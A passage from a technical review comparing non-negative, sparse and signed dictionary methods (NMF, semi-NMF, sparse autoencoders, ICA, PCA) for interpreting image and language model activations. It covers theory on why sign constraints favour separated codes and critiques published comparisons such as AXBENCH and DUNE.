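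The human studies of CRAFT tested the method as a whole. In one, participants studied explanations of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new images. A score of 1 means they did as well as people who had no explanations. On a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, ACE 1.15 and the best of six heatmap methods 1.34. On a classifier of leaf images, CRAFT scored 1.15, ACE 1.05 and the best heatmap method 1.13. On two species of fox, no method helped, and CRAFT scored 0.87. ACE uses k-means, but it also cuts images into segments, fills in the background and discards outliers, so its lower scores can't be attributed to k-means alone.

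A second study used an intruder test like the one for word vectors, with four crops from one concept and a fifth from another. Thirty-six machine-learning experts found the intruder 70 percent of the time for concepts and 75 percent for sub-concepts. Thirty-seven non-experts found it 61 percent of the time for concepts and 67 percent for sub-concepts, and only their improvement was significant. All these directions came from NMF, so the test shows that NMF concepts can be coherent, but not whether signed ones would be less so.

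### From image classifiers to language models

Jay Alammar brought the approach to language models with Ecco, an open-source library he introduced in 2020. Ecco records the activations of GPT-2's MLP neurons on a passage of text, factorizes them with NMF and colours each token by how active a group of neurons is there. Some groups follow grammatical features, and others follow the text's content. As in the work on GoogLeNet, the evidence comes from looking at the display.

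In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) factorized the hidden states of the language model BERT. They used non-negative codes with a sparsity penalty, but allowed dictionary entries of any sign. Directions active in the lower layers often corresponded to one sense of a word, such as "left" as a form of "leave". Others, active in higher layers, responded to sentence patterns or more distant context. Yun and colleagues read the passages with the largest coefficients. For some patterns, they also edited the text to see whether the coefficient dropped, which tests what a direction responds to but not whether BERT uses it.

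Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) adapted CRAFT's approach to text classifiers in *COCKATIEL*. They applied NMF to the last layer of models that judge the sentiment of reviews and ranked the concepts by sensitivity analysis. They checked the concepts against passages that people had marked as describing particular aspects of a beer, such as its aroma. They also intervened on the model by removing concepts and measuring how the predictions changed, but they did this to validate the NMF concepts, not to find out what non-negativity contributed.

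### Getting round negative activations

NMF cannot rebuild a negative number, and most vectors inside a transformer contain many. The remedies differ in what they give up.

Ecco sets negative activations to zero before factorizing. For GPT-2's neurons, this changes each activation only slightly, because GELU's negative values are small. The same step would badly distort the residual stream, where negative entries can be as large as positive ones. For example, it would turn both (2, −3) and (2, −0.5) into (2, 0).

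CRAFT requires a layer that ends in a ReLU. Using such a layer discards no information from its activations, but the requirement limits which layers a researcher can study, and many language models have none that qualify.

Semi-NMF accepts data of any sign, and Shafran and colleagues later used it to factorize MLP activations. Because its dictionary is unconstrained, it needs a second requirement to favour particular directions. Yun and colleagues used a sparsity penalty for this, as did a study of models that process both images and text.

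### Twenty directions for the word "dog"

In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) studied DePALM, which captions images by passing the output of an image encoder to OPT-6.7B, a language model. OPT's MLP neurons use ReLU, so plain NMF could have factorized their activations. Parekh and colleagues chose the residual stream instead because it combines the results of all earlier layers. They gave its negative entries as the reason for using semi-NMF.

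They built a separate dictionary for each word. For "dog", they selected 3,693 images for which the model's caption and a human caption both contained the word. For each image, they took the residual-stream vector near the end of the network, 4,096 numbers long, from which the model predicted "dog". They then looked for 20 directions with a version of Hoyer's non-negative sparse coding that allows negative entries in the data and the dictionary. They set λ, the strength of the penalty on the coefficients, to 1.

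Parekh and colleagues described each direction with the images that had the largest coefficients for it and with a list of words, which they obtained by applying the model's own output layer to the direction. The 20 directions included ones for hot dogs, black dogs, brown dogs, puppies, long hair, running or playing, and dogs together with cats.

For the comparison of methods, they took new images, found the direction with the largest coefficient for each image and measured how well the direction's words matched the image. The score came from CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. They also measured what fraction of a direction's words it shared with other directions, since 20 directions that all mean "dog" would be of little use. The averages over 30 common nouns were:

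| Dictionary | Match with the image | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.547 | 0.050 |
| k-means | 0.637 | 0.452 |
| Semi-NMF with penalty | 0.631 | 0.156 |
| The longest data vectors themselves | 0.626 | 0.443 |

For comparison, random words scored 0.516 and human captions 0.763. Parekh and colleagues also tested eight more nouns one at a time. Semi-NMF matched the images significantly better than PCA on all eight, but differed significantly from k-means on only two, doing better on "cat" and worse on "cake". They concluded that semi-NMF offers the best balance between matching the images and keeping the concepts distinct.

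That conclusion holds for the methods as wholes, but the table gives little evidence about the effect of non-negative codes, because k-means and semi-NMF both have them and still differ greatly in how many words their directions share. This is probably because k-means directions are averages of "dog" vectors, which all have a lot in common. Parekh and colleagues suggest that PCA directions share almost no words because they are perpendicular.

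PCA's match score may be low for reasons unrelated to how readable its directions are. PCA usually subtracts the average vector first, which removes what all the "dog" vectors share, including many of the words that would fit any picture of a dog. Parekh and colleagues also chose the top direction by the absolute size of its coefficient, but always took its words from the positive end. If an image's top coefficient was −5, they compared the image with the words for +5, a mismatch that cannot occur with non-negative codes.

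Parekh and colleagues labelled about 160 test images of dogs by hand and checked which ones strongly activated each direction. All the images that activated the hot-dog direction showed hot dogs, and 93 percent of those that activated the black-dog direction showed black dogs. Only half of those that activated the bulldog direction showed bulldogs, because it also responded to toy dogs. Sparse non-negative codes can therefore still mix concepts. These tests all concern what the directions detect, and Parekh and colleagues did not test whether changing a coefficient changed the caption.

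They did vary the number of directions from 10 to 50 for "dog" and "cat". The match scores stayed about the same, and directions generally shared fewer words as the dictionary grew. They could have varied the sign constraint just as easily, because they computed semi-NMF with a standard sparse-coding program, using an option that forces the code to be positive. With that option off, the same program would have produced signed sparse codes with 20 directions, and adjusting λ could have made them as sparse as the semi-NMF codes. The published comparison doesn't include such signed codes.

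## Why a cost on activity makes the sign constraint matter, 2022 to 2026

In semi-NMF, the sign constraint rules out little because there is no penalty for raising every coefficient above zero. Neuroscientists had a reason to penalize such shifts, since a neuron's firing rate can't be negative and firing uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) that in linear networks these two constraints together favour neurons that each respond to a single independent factor, even without an overcomplete dictionary.

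### Two sources and two neurons

Suppose two sources, s₁ and s₂, vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and two neurons have to represent both. A separated code gives each neuron one source. A mixed code rotates the sources by 45 degrees, so that one neuron carries (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and the other (s₁ − s₂)/√2. A linear readout can recover the sources exactly from either code, with weights of the same total size. Let the energy of a code be its mean squared activity, summed over the neurons.

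If activity can be negative, every neuron in both codes has mean zero and variance 1/3. Both codes then use the same energy, 2/3, so minimizing energy doesn't favor either one.

If activity can't be negative, each neuron needs a constant shift that raises its lowest value to zero. In the separated code the lowest value is −1, so the shift is 1 and the energy is

2 · (1/3 + 1) = 8/3

In the mixed code, the first neuron reaches −√2 when both sources are at −1, and the second does so when s₁ is −1 and s₂ is 1. Both need a shift of √2, and the energy is

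2 · (1/3 + 2) = 14/3

The sign constraint makes the shifts necessary, and the activity cost makes large shifts expensive. Neither would favour the separated code without the other.

Whittington and colleagues' first theorem covers any number of independent sources with mean zero, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. Let Mⱼₖ be the weight of source k in neuron j. With the smallest shifts that keep every neuron non-negative, the energy is

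(1 + a²/σ²) · C + a² · (the sum of |Mⱼₖ| · |Mⱼₗ| over all neurons j and all sources k ≠ l)

C is the total variance of the neurons, which the theorem holds fixed so that the network can't save energy by becoming inactive. The second term is zero only if every neuron responds to at most one source. In the example, C is 2/3, the first term is 8/3, and mixing adds 2.

In the second theorem, the network receives only linear mixtures of the sources and must rebuild those mixtures through readout weights, which act as a dictionary of fixed total size. If the mixing directions are perpendicular and equally long, the lowest-energy code again separates the sources.

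### Sparse and uniform sources

Whittington and colleagues trained linear autoencoders with ten neurons on 50-dimensional mixtures of six independent, uniform sources. The neurons separated the sources only when the training included non-negativity, a cost on activity and a cost on weights. In a similar network trained to predict a target, a sparsity penalty on absolute activity did not separate the sources at any strength they tried. They concluded that ReLU helps by constraining the sign of activity, not by producing zeros.

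The two-source example shows why the penalty failed. With signed activity, the mean absolute values add up to 1 for the separated code and about 0.94 for the mixed one, so a sparsity penalty slightly favours mixing.

This result separates non-negativity from sparsity, which few experiments do, but it depends on the sources being uniform. If each source is instead zero nine times out of ten and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability, the mean absolute values add up to 0.2 for the separated code and about 0.27 for the mixed one, so a sparsity penalty favours separation without any sign constraint. Similarly, when Whittington and colleagues used six categories, with only one present at a time, their constraints and a sparsity penalty each gave the categories separate neurons. Concepts in text resemble these cases more than uniform sources, since any given concept is absent from most passages.

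### Why the corners decide

If the two sources can instead take only values in the diamond |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1, one must be zero whenever the other is at an extreme. A separated neuron still reaches −1 and needs a shift of 1, so the two squared shifts add 2 to the energy. A mixed neuron now falls no lower than −1/√2, so the squared shifts add only 1. The variances contribute the same amount to both codes, so the mixed code has lower energy.

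Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derived the exact condition for any finite dataset. Subtract the mean from each source, and flip its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum. The separated code is optimal if and only if every set of weights w that mixes two or more sources satisfies

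(min w · s)² + (the sum of wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ over all j ≠ k) > (the sum of (wⱼ · min sⱼ)² over all j)

Each minimum is over the dataset, and ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ is the average product of two sources. The first term is the squared shift of a mixed neuron, and the second corrects for correlations. The right-hand side is the sum of the squared shifts of the separate neurons that could replace the mixed neuron.

For two uncorrelated sources with a minimum of −1, the inequality can be replaced by a drawing of every combination of values that occurs, with a rubber band stretched around the points. The separated code is optimal if the enclosed area contains the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The square contains this circle, but the diamond does not. Trimming the square's four corners equally keeps separation optimal until the shape becomes a regular octagon, with about 17 percent of the area removed. If the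 sources are correlated, the circle becomes an ellipse.

The corners matter because a mixed neuron's shift must be large enough for the worst case. If both sources ever reach −1 together, however rarely, a neuron that adds them needs the full shift. Independent sources always fill in the corners because every combination of their values can occur. Strongly correlated sources can also fill them in, and the separated code then remains optimal.

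The finding that a single rare data point can decide the outcome depends on assuming perfect reconstruction. Dorrell and colleagues tested a dataset with only the four corners of a square, one of which had a probability of 1 percent. When they reduced the penalty on reconstruction errors, the network stopped representing the rare corner accurately and mixed the sources.

They also tested networks that the theorem does not cover. In one task, a network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions contained it and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. The hidden layer used ReLU, with costs on activity and weights. When region and position were independent, individual neurons specialized in one of the two answers. Neurons mixed the answers much more when corner combinations of region and position were excluded than when added correlations made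 the answers equally dependent but left all the corners in place.

The same distinction may explain two conflicting experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. In one, rewards had fixed locations, and the cells' firing patterns warped towards them. In the other, periods with randomly placed rewards alternated with periods in which rewards had specific places, and the cells continued to represent location alone. Location and reward were correlated in both experiments, but only the second allowed all combinations of the two. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a simplified version of the task, and the networks' neurons mixed location and reward only when every room had fixed rewards.

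### Opposed pairs of neurons

Whittington and colleagues' second theorem holds only if each neuron's activity is a linear function of the sources, a condition the published version omitted. A corrected version credits Jacob Zavatone-Veth with spotting the error and includes a counterexample with four neurons. For each rotated source, such as (s₁ + s₂)/√2, one neuron carries the positive part and another carries the magnitude of the negative part. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signed value, so no neuron needs a shift. Every neuron mixes both sources, yet the energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with readout weights of the same size.

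With such pairs, the rotation no longer affects the energy. Opposed pairs for s₁ and s₂ themselves also have an energy of 2/3, so minimizing energy favors neither the separated nor the mixed version. The pairs rewrite a signed code as a non-negative code over twice as many directions, and the extra neurons restore the freedom to rotate that the sign constraint had removed.

An SAE can form pairs of latents with opposite directions because it has a ReLU encoder and many more latents than dimensions. Only one member of a pair is active at a time, so the usual penalty on the sum of the coefficients is the same for a pair as for one signed latent. To the extent that its latents form such pairs, an SAE works like a signed sparse code, and the choice of directions depends on the sparsity penalty.

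Even for linear codes, penalizing the sum of activity favors separation less strongly than penalizing the squares. A single neuron that carries s₁ + s₂ needs a shift of 2 and has a mean activity of 2, the same total as two separate neurons with shifts of 1 each. Dorrell and colleagues proved that, when all corner combinations occur, separation is optimal under a penalty on any power of activity above one. For the plain sum, they proved only that a separated code is at least as good as a mixed one.

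### Image features with a ReLU at the end

Contrastive learning trains an image network without labels, by teaching it to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image, such as two crops, and dissimilar features to different images. The training objective usually measures similarity with dot products. Rotating all the feature vectors together leaves these dot products unchanged, so the objective does not favor individual features that correspond to something recognizable.

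Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, removed this freedom by applying ReLU to the network's output. They proved that, for one form of the objective, training is then equivalent to a symmetric kind of NMF,

A ≈ FFᵀ with F ≥ 0

where A records how likely each two altered images are to come from the same original, after rescaling, and each row of F holds the rescaled features of one image.

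This method has no separate penalty on activity, but its objective penalizes overlap between different images. Two non-negative feature vectors have a dot product of zero only if they share no active features, whereas signed vectors such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) can use the same features and still have a dot product of zero. Adding a constant to every feature would make unrelated images look similar, so this objective penalizes that shift, while the semi-NMF objective does not.

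With ReLU, about 90 percent of the features were zero for any given image, while the ordinary features were almost never zero. The non-negative features were also less correlated with one another. To measure interpretability, Wang and colleagues took the images that activated each feature and calculated the share that belonged to the most common class. The non-negative features scored higher. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the images that most strongly activated an ordinary feature often came from quite different classes, such as deer and airplanes. However, some of the non-negative features went unused, and in one case 86 of the 512 were inactive on every image.

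The comparison changes the output's sign constraint but not the training objective, so a larger dictionary can't explain the improvement. But ReLU made the features both non-negative and sparse, and the experiment included no equally sparse signed features. The class score may also favour sparse features automatically. If "activated" means any nonzero value, a dense feature is active on nearly every image, so on ten equally large classes it can't score much above 10 percent, even if its largest values all belong to one class. The test also involved no human interpretation of the features.

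Wang and colleagues also proved that the features are unique up to order and scale under certain conditions. The main one is that every hidden class has at least one image that belongs to no other class, which resembles Donoho and Stodden's separability condition for NMF.

### What an optimal sparse dictionary contains

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, asked which properties of SAE features follow from the training objective alone. The objective is the one used in Hoyer's non-negative sparse coding, but it allows dictionary entries of any sign and adds a learned constant vector b to every reconstruction. The theory gives each data vector its best possible code, which a real SAE's encoder can only approximate.

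Dorrell solved the case where the data are single numbers, so a direction can only be +1 or −1. When the sparsity penalty is weak, the reconstruction is almost exact, and the activity needed to represent a number x equals its distance from b. If x is spread uniformly between −1 and 1, a single latent requires b = −1 and has a mean activity of 1. Two opposed latents allow b = 0, which reduces the total mean activity to 1/2, and adding more latents does not reduce it further.

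In general, the best b is the median, which minimizes the average distance to the data. If x is at its lowest value more than half the time, the median equals that value, so no data lies below it and one latent is enough. Otherwise the optimal code uses two opposed latents, and researchers have found such pairs in trained SAEs. A signed code would need only one latent in either case, so an opposed pair is not evidence that the model itself stores two separate concepts.

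For larger dictionaries, Dorrell derived conditions that any optimum must satisfy. One of them concerns two latents i and j whose directions form an angle with cosine c. Consider only the data for which latent i is off, and for each data vector calculate

(activity of latent j) / (mean activity of latent j) − 1

The number −c must lie between the smallest and largest of these values. Suppose a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does. Whenever "dog" is off, so is "labrador", and the only value is −1. Then c must be 1, so the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a general "dog" latent alongside a "labrador" latent that fires only with it, but it can contain a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on labradors. Researchers call this gap in the "dog" latent "feature absorption".

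The penalty on activity would favor this just as much in a signed code. As with the double bars in Hoyer's artificial images, representing a combination with one direction incurs a smaller penalty than using two directions that add up to it.

Dorrell showed that, with enough latents, one optimal solution gives every data point its own latent, although points on the same ray from b can share one. A sparsity penalty combined with a very large dictionary therefore favours using a single latent for a whole combination of factors. In Whittington and colleagues' setting, those factors would have separate neurons.

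### From known factors to language models

The separation theorems assume a known list of factors, so that one can check which combinations occur. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and many pairs of concepts do not occur in every combination, since no text is about a labrador but not about a dog. The models' own neurons also meet only some of the conditions. Ordinary training does not penalize their activity, so even ReLU neurons have the sign constraint without the penalty that makes it effective. Whittington and colleagues found mixed neurons whenever they left out one of their constraints, so polysemantic neurons in language models are unsurprising under this theory. Even with all the constraints, deep networks trained on nonlinear mixtures separated the factors only in their later layers.

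SAEs do have an activity cost, and Dorrell tested the condition on pairs of latents in an SAE trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The 3,700 sufficiently active latents form about 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition on the kind of text used for training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and they became more frequent as Dorrell applied the SAE to layers farther from the one it was trained on.

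The theory therefore fits at least one trained SAE, but sparse latents meet its condition easily. Two latents with perpendicular directions meet it if each is sometimes more active than its average while the other is off, and both are sometimes off together. The condition also concerns only the SAE's own objective, so latents can meet it whether or not they match concepts that GPT-2 uses.

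## Sparse autoencoders as non-negative sparse coding, 2023 to 2026

A real SAE has to compute each code in a single pass, unlike the ideal SAEs in Dorrell's theory. The usual encoder formula is one step of an algorithm for Hoyer's non-negative sparse coding, with a dictionary whose entries can be positive or negative. Barez and colleagues place SAEs in a line of sparse coding research dating back to the 1990s.

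### One step toward the best code

For one data vector x and a dictionary Z whose directions have length 1, the objective is to minimize

½‖x − Zy‖² + λ · (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) subject to y ≥ 0

Proximal gradient descent, a standard algorithm for such problems, alternates between a step that reduces the squared error and a correction for the penalty and the constraint. From y = 0 and with a step size of 1, the first round goes like this:

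1. The squared-error term falls fastest in the direction Zᵀx, so the step leads to u = Zᵀx. Each entry of u is the dot product of x with one direction.
2. The correction finds the non-negative y that minimizes ½‖y − u‖² + λ · (the sum of y). This is a separate problem for each coefficient, and the solution is uᵢ − λ, or zero if that number is negative.

The result is

y = ReLU(Zᵀx − λ)

This is an SAE encoder that uses the dictionary directions as its weights and −λ as its bias. Cunningham and colleagues used this form in 2023, but their SAE learned a separate bias for each latent. Many later SAEs also learn encoder weights that differ from the dictionary.

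Without the sign constraint, the penalty applies to absolute values, and the correction becomes soft thresholding. It sets entries of u that are closer to zero than λ to zero and moves the rest toward zero by λ.

Suppose x = (3, −2, 0.5), the dictionary is the three coordinate axes, and λ = 1. The dot products are the entries of x. The ReLU rule gives the code (2, 0, 0), and soft thresholding gives (2, −1, 0). Both remove the 0.5 and shrink the 3, but only the signed code keeps part of the −2. Its squared error is 2.25, compared with 5.25 for the non-negative code. Adding the direction (0, −1, 0) to the dictionary removes this difference, because the ReLU code becomes (2, 0, 0, 1) and produces the same reconstruction as the signed code.

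The sign constraint also changes the sparsity. At the same λ, soft thresholding keeps large dot products of either sign, while ReLU keeps only the positive ones. If both signs are equally common, the signed code has twice as many nonzero coefficients. A fair test of the sign constraint therefore has to adjust λ so that both codes are equally sparse.

This single step gives the best code when the directions are perpendicular, but usually not when they are similar. For the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the vector (1, 0) and λ = 0.1, the encoder gives (0.9, 0.7), although the best code is (0.9, 0). This happens because the encoder computes each coefficient without subtracting what the others already account for. A learned bias of −0.8 would keep the second latent off here, but that latent would then also stay off when its concept is only weakly present.

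Overcomplete dictionaries generally need a smaller step size to guarantee that the error falls. The smaller step multiplies the whole code by a constant and doesn't change which latents are active.

### JumpReLU, TopK and the decoder bias

Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models, uses the JumpReLU encoder. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the encoder's formula, which keeps a value unchanged if it reaches the latent's learned threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. If θ is positive, the output is never negative. Training penalizes the number of nonzero coefficients instead of their sum, so the penalty doesn't shrink large values.

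A signed version of JumpReLU would be just as easy to justify. Suppose the directions are perpendicular and the objective is half the squared error plus a penalty of λ for each nonzero coefficient. Keeping the coefficient uᵢ reduces the error term by uᵢ²/2, so it lowers the objective whenever |uᵢ| exceeds √(2λ). JumpReLU applies this kind of test only to positive values.

TopK encoders keep the k largest values and set the others to zero. The ranking uses signed values, so 0.5 ranks above −2. A negative value can be kept only if fewer than k values are positive, which would hardly ever happen with thousands of latents and a k of about 20. Many implementations add a ReLU to exclude even that case.

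| Encoder | Code for the dot products (3, −2, 0.5) |
|---|---|
| ReLU with bias −1 | (2, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU with threshold 1 | (3, 0, 0) |
| TopK with k = 2 | (3, 0, 0.5) |
| Soft thresholding with λ = 1 | (2, −1, 0) |
| The two largest absolute values | (3, −2, 0) |

Cunningham and colleagues' SAE had no decoder bias b (a constant vector added to every reconstruction), so its reconstructions had to lie in a cone that starts at the origin. Most current SAEs have this bias, so their cone starts at b. In the example, subtracting b = (0, −2, 0) from x leaves (3, 0, 0.5), which the three axes can rebuild exactly with non-negative coefficients. Adding b back then gives x. The same SAE still could not exactly rebuild a vector with −3 in the second position.

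The bias also affects what a zero coefficient means. In this example, a zero on the second axis stands for −2.

### Random directions, PCA and ICA as baselines

Cunningham and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream of small Pythia language models, with twice as many latents as dimensions. To score a feature, they had a language model describe the feature from texts that activated it, then use the description to predict the feature's activations on other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features from one layer, scores ranged from −0.11 for a feature described as "actions performed by a subject or object" to 0.57 for one that responded mainly to the number 5.

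The comparison covered 150 features from each method. On average, SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, about the same as ICA in layer 4, and barely higher than the baselines in the final layer.

The most useful baselines for judging the sign constraint are random directions and the individual dimensions of the residual stream, because Cunningham and colleagues set the negative activations of both to zero. These baselines had non-negative codes but scored lower than the SAE, so a non-negative code is not enough to produce readable features. The comparison doesn't show what else is needed, because the SAE was also much sparser, had directions fitted to the data, and had twice as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions.

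Cunningham and colleagues mention zeroing negative values only for the other two baselines, so PCA and ICA probably kept theirs. If so, both methods differed from the SAE in all three properties.

In another experiment, they gave a model sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which should continue with "Bob". They then ran the model on a version with a different name in place of "Bob", and copied feature activations from that run into the original one until the predictions matched. This took fewer and smaller changes with SAE features than with principal components. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. It still had a ReLU encoder, so the sign constraint can't explain the difference.

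But stronger penalties also made the SAEs reconstruct the activations less accurately, so even changing all their features left a larger mismatch in the predictions.

### Labels from one end of a direction

In a signed code, a label based on the texts with the highest activations leaves out the texts with large negative coefficients. This problem doesn't arise in a non-negative code, where each direction has only a positive end.

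Suppose a direction has the coefficient 4 on legal texts, −4 on recipes and 0 on everything else, and legal texts and recipes each make up a tenth of the collection. A person who reads only the highest-scoring texts will label the direction "legal texts". The label looks perfect in a test that also uses only those texts, but across the whole collection the correlation between its predictions and the coefficients is about 0.75, because it doesn't predict the negative coefficients on recipes. Setting the negative coefficients to zero raises the correlation to 1 without changing the direction.

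Testing only the top examples favours signed codes because it ignores the negative end of each direction, while testing a one-sided label on all coefficients favours non-negative codes. A signed direction does worst if only its negative end has a clear meaning, since the label then describes the wrong end. This can happen by chance with PCA or ICA.

If Cunningham and colleagues kept the negative values for PCA and ICA, part of the SAE's advantage could come from the scoring method. Relabelling the same components using both their most positive and most negative activations would show how much.

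### Directions learned from labelled examples

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested whether SAE latents are useful for detecting and steering concepts. They used two layers from each of two Gemma 2 models and sampled 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. They had a language model generate passages expressing each concept and paired these with ordinary passages.

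The latent labelled with the concept was compared with several methods that use 144 labelled passages. The simplest, difference in means, averages the activations for passages with the concept and subtracts the average for passages without it. Another, ReFT-r1, trains one direction to both detect the concept and steer the model.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
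| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking or instructing a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score, which runs from 0 to 2, combines ratings for how well the steered text includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English. A low rating on any of these lowers the score sharply.

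Difference in means has no sign restriction, no sparse code and no dictionary shared between concepts, so none of these three properties is necessary for detecting a concept when labelled examples are available. Restricting the detector's output to non-negative values also made little difference. ReFT-r1 does this with a ReLU and difference in means doesn't, but their detection scores did not differ significantly.

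The SAE's low detection score seems to come mostly from the automatic labels on its latents. Using labelled passages to choose a latent from the same SAE closes about 90 percent of the gap to difference in means. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which often name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. However, choosing the latent with labelled passages didn't improve steering, so a latent that detects a concept well may still be poor at producing it.

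The SAE beat PCA on both tests, but the two methods differ in sign, sparsity and number of directions. Wu and colleagues also fitted PCA only to the passages with the concept and subtracted their average first, which removed what those passages have in common, as in Parekh and colleagues' comparison. Fitting PCA to all the passages made no significant difference, though. A PCA component can also rank the passages backwards unless something fixes its sign.

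### Better labels for the same latents

Jørgensen and Hansen presented their 2026 paper as a partial rebuttal. They labelled Gemma Scope latents using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They filtered out latents with little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches.

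Steering with these latents achieved scores on several forums close to those Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but prompting still did better.

This result is compatible with the earlier one because Wu and colleagues sampled from the published labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches. The comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA scores came from different concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that these concepts were easier. But easier concepts alone don't fully explain why the gap between steering and prompting nearly closed on the rating for including the concept.

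Their main experiments used SAEs with about 131,000 latents, of which only 10 or 11 were active on a typical token. Less sparse SAEs steered about as well, so Jørgensen and Hansen concluded that very high sparsity may not be crucial for steering. All the SAEs used JumpReLU, which made their codes non-negative. Even the less sparse ones left most latents at zero, so the result doesn't show that a dense code would work.

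### A second look at ICA

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the usual ICA procedure on one million activations from each layer of GPT-2 small, and it converged in only 2 of 12 layers. They rescaled every activation vector to length 1, accepted a result if at least 95 percent of the components had converged, and looked for fewer components in difficult layers. The first two changes alone gave usable results in 10 layers.

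ICA first rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. It then looks for perpendicular directions along which the rescaled data are as far as possible from a normal distribution. It finds at most one component per dimension, or 768 for GPT-2 small, while public SAEs for such models have many thousands of latents.

Liu and Han compared the methods on three language models with two tests from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for SAEs. In sparse probing, a classifier tries to recognize a concept from only a few coefficients. ICA was competitive with public SAEs on this test and consistently better than PCA. The other test removes the directions associated with one concept and checks whether this disrupts a classifier for that concept without affecting classifiers for other concepts. ICA did better than public SAEs on this test when the number of directions removed was small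 or moderate.

Since ICA differs from an SAE in all three properties, its scores show only that a signed code with no more directions than dimensions can perform well on these tests. Comparing ICA with PCA is more informative. Both have signed codes and neither is overcomplete, so ICA's advantage must come from something else, most likely its search for directions with non-Gaussian distributions.

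That search tends to find approximately sparse directions, because a coefficient that is near zero on most tokens and large on a few is far from normally distributed. Few of ICA's coefficients are exactly zero, however. Liu and Han also expected useful directions to favour one sign. ICA's success therefore weakens the case for overcompleteness and for strictly requiring non-negative coefficients more than it weakens the case for sparsity.

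They labelled components by hand and inspected both the positive and the negative end "when needed", so their labels were less one-sided than usual. They found that the components farthest from a normal distribution needed less surrounding text to activate, which makes them easier to explain from examples. Tests based on short examples may favour such features over ones that depend on a whole paragraph.

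Liu and Han recommend ICA as a low-compute first look at a layer, not as a replacement for SAEs. Many ICA directions resemble SAE latents, but some have no close match in the SAE. The ICA directions often respond to many words related to a concept, while SAE latents more often respond to particular tokens.

### The same constraints with different results

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compared PCA, semi-NMF and several kinds of SAE on a 768-dimensional layer from each of two image models, DINOv2 and a classifier trained on ImageNet-21k. Semi-NMF and the plain SAE had the same sign constraint, the same penalty on the sum of the coefficients, and the same dictionary size, with eight times as many directions as the layer had dimensions. The main difference was that semi-NMF solves for each code by repeated updates, while the SAE uses an encoder.

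Their own method, DUNE, splits each neuron into several subunits. It takes the image regions that activate the neuron most strongly and groups them by which neurons in the previous layer contributed. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits so that their activations always add up to the neuron's original activation. In terms of A ≈ ZY, the subunits of one neuron share a dictionary direction and differ only in their coefficients, which are dense and can be negative.

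Bağcı and colleagues used three main measures of readability:

- Three vision-language models looked at the nine images that most strongly activated each of two units and chose the more coherent set. The score is the percentage of comparisons won.
- A coherence score measured how similar the model's own representations were across the 100 most strongly activating images.
- A prediction score measured how well a single concept predicted a unit's activation on all test images, including those with low activations.

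In the table, the first number in each cell is for DINOv2 and the second is for the ImageNet-21k classifier.

| Method | Code | Directions per dimension | Comparisons won | Coherence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | signed | 1 | 42.8 / 39.8 | 36.2 / 36.4 | 10.5 / 11.3 |
| PCA | signed | 0.25 | 53.9 / 42.3 | 33.0 / 35.6 | 14.5 / 12.2 |
| Semi-NMF with penalty | non-negative | 8 | 78.1 / 46.6 | 51.2 / 41.9 | 25.7 / 14.6 |
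| Plain SAE | non-negative | 8 | 35.3 / 49.2 | 19.3 / 54.6 | 10.8 / 34.6 |
| TopK SAE | non-negative | 8 | 47.4 / 55.4 | 47.6 / 54.5 | 26.7 / 34.1 |
| Archetypal SAE | non-negative | 8 | 55.8 / 62.8 | 51.6 / 59.2 | 33.0 / 45.1 |
| DUNE | signed | about 8 | 66.9 / 79.1 | 64.9 / 71.1 | 34.1 / 42.9 |

Semi-NMF beat the plain SAE on all three measures on DINOv2 and lost on all three on the other model. The sign constraint and dictionary size were the same, so neither can explain this reversal. The actual sparsity may have differed, because Bağcı and colleagues chose the penalty strength separately for each method. They also fitted semi-NMF to a smaller sample of 400,000 activation vectors to save memory. Gaps as large as 40 points can therefore arise from fitting details alone, so all comparisons between PCA and SAEs that change several properties at once should be treated with caution.

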